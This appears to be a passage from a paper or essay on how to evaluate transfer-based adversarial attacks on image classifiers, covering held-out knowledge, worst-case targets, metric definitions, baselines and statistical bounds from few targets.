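Most papers on transfer build an attack on one or more stand-in networks and test it on others, without trying to bracket the best attack. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect on a real target, provided the test withholds whatever the attacker is supposed not to know. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort that knowledge into four kinds: the model, the data, the training process and any defence. They complain that descriptions of published attacks are often vague about it, which makes the results hard to compare.

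Their categories suggest what to hold out. Testing on a target with a new architecture but the same training images only measures how well the attack works without knowledge of the model. Bose and colleagues varied the architecture and the training data in separate experiments, which shows the effect of each, but a no-box attacker may know neither. Changing the training method also matters, because robustly trained targets are usually the hardest to attack.

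An average over targets can hide that difficulty. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 comparison of transfer attacks mentioned earlier, DRA beat a single gradient step by about 31 points on the adversarially trained target, but that gain raises the average over all 13 targets by only 2.4 points. With 1,000 images, each rate has a margin of sampling error of about three points, so most of the seven generator attacks are hard to tell apart from the single gradient step on that target. Headline results should therefore include the rate on the hardest target as well as the mean.

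Papers also report different quantities under similar names. Suppose a network classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly and an attack changes 30% of its predictions, which is a fooling rate of 30%. The error rate rises to 40% if all the changes turn correct predictions into wrong ones, but only to 20% if some of them correct every original mistake. Other papers count success only on images that the network first labelled correctly, which gives a third number.

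Comparisons should also account for accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* classify 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, so 6 to 18 percentage points of their error under attack were there beforehand. A transfer test can use the benchmark's pairs of robust and ordinary networks to separate the effect of robust training from that of the architecture. The radii should match too. The 2026 comparison allowed 16/255, four times the radius that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so its rates can't be compared with results at the smaller radius.

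Weak baselines have probably misled more readers than any of this. Comparing an attack with unaltered images and with random noise of the same size shows how much of the error the attack causes. Older attacks should get the same stand-in models, computing time and tuning as the new one. A conclusion can depend heavily on the attack used for comparison. The mixtures of networks looked robust until Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked them properly, and the universal directions beat an ordinary vector that performed suspiciously poorly.

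### What a handful of targets can show

Even a careful transfer test gives only an upper bound on the attack's guarantee, m(a). Suppose the attack fools the hardest of 13 targets on 40% of images, where fooling means that the target misclassifies the image. Then m(a) is at most 40% for any class that contains that target. Testing more targets cannot give a lower bound, because the class also contains untested networks, including those trained on the attack.

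A weaker conclusion is possible if the targets are a random sample of the networks people use. Suppose the attack causes an error rate of at least 50% on all n targets, and let s be the share of networks in use on which it reaches that error rate. The chance of drawing n such targets is sⁿ. With 13 targets, this chance is below 5% if s is below about 79%, so one can be 95% confident that the attack reaches that error rate on at least 79% of networks in use. With five targets, the figure is 55%. Raising it to 95% requires 59 targets.

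Published tests rarely support even that conclusion. Their targets are not randomly sampled, and are usually well-known networks, conventionally trained on the same ImageNet or CIFAR-10 images. Success on all of them is good evidence that the attack will work on similar networks, which may be all that an attacker needs. But only the most resistant classifier is informative about the minimum over the class.
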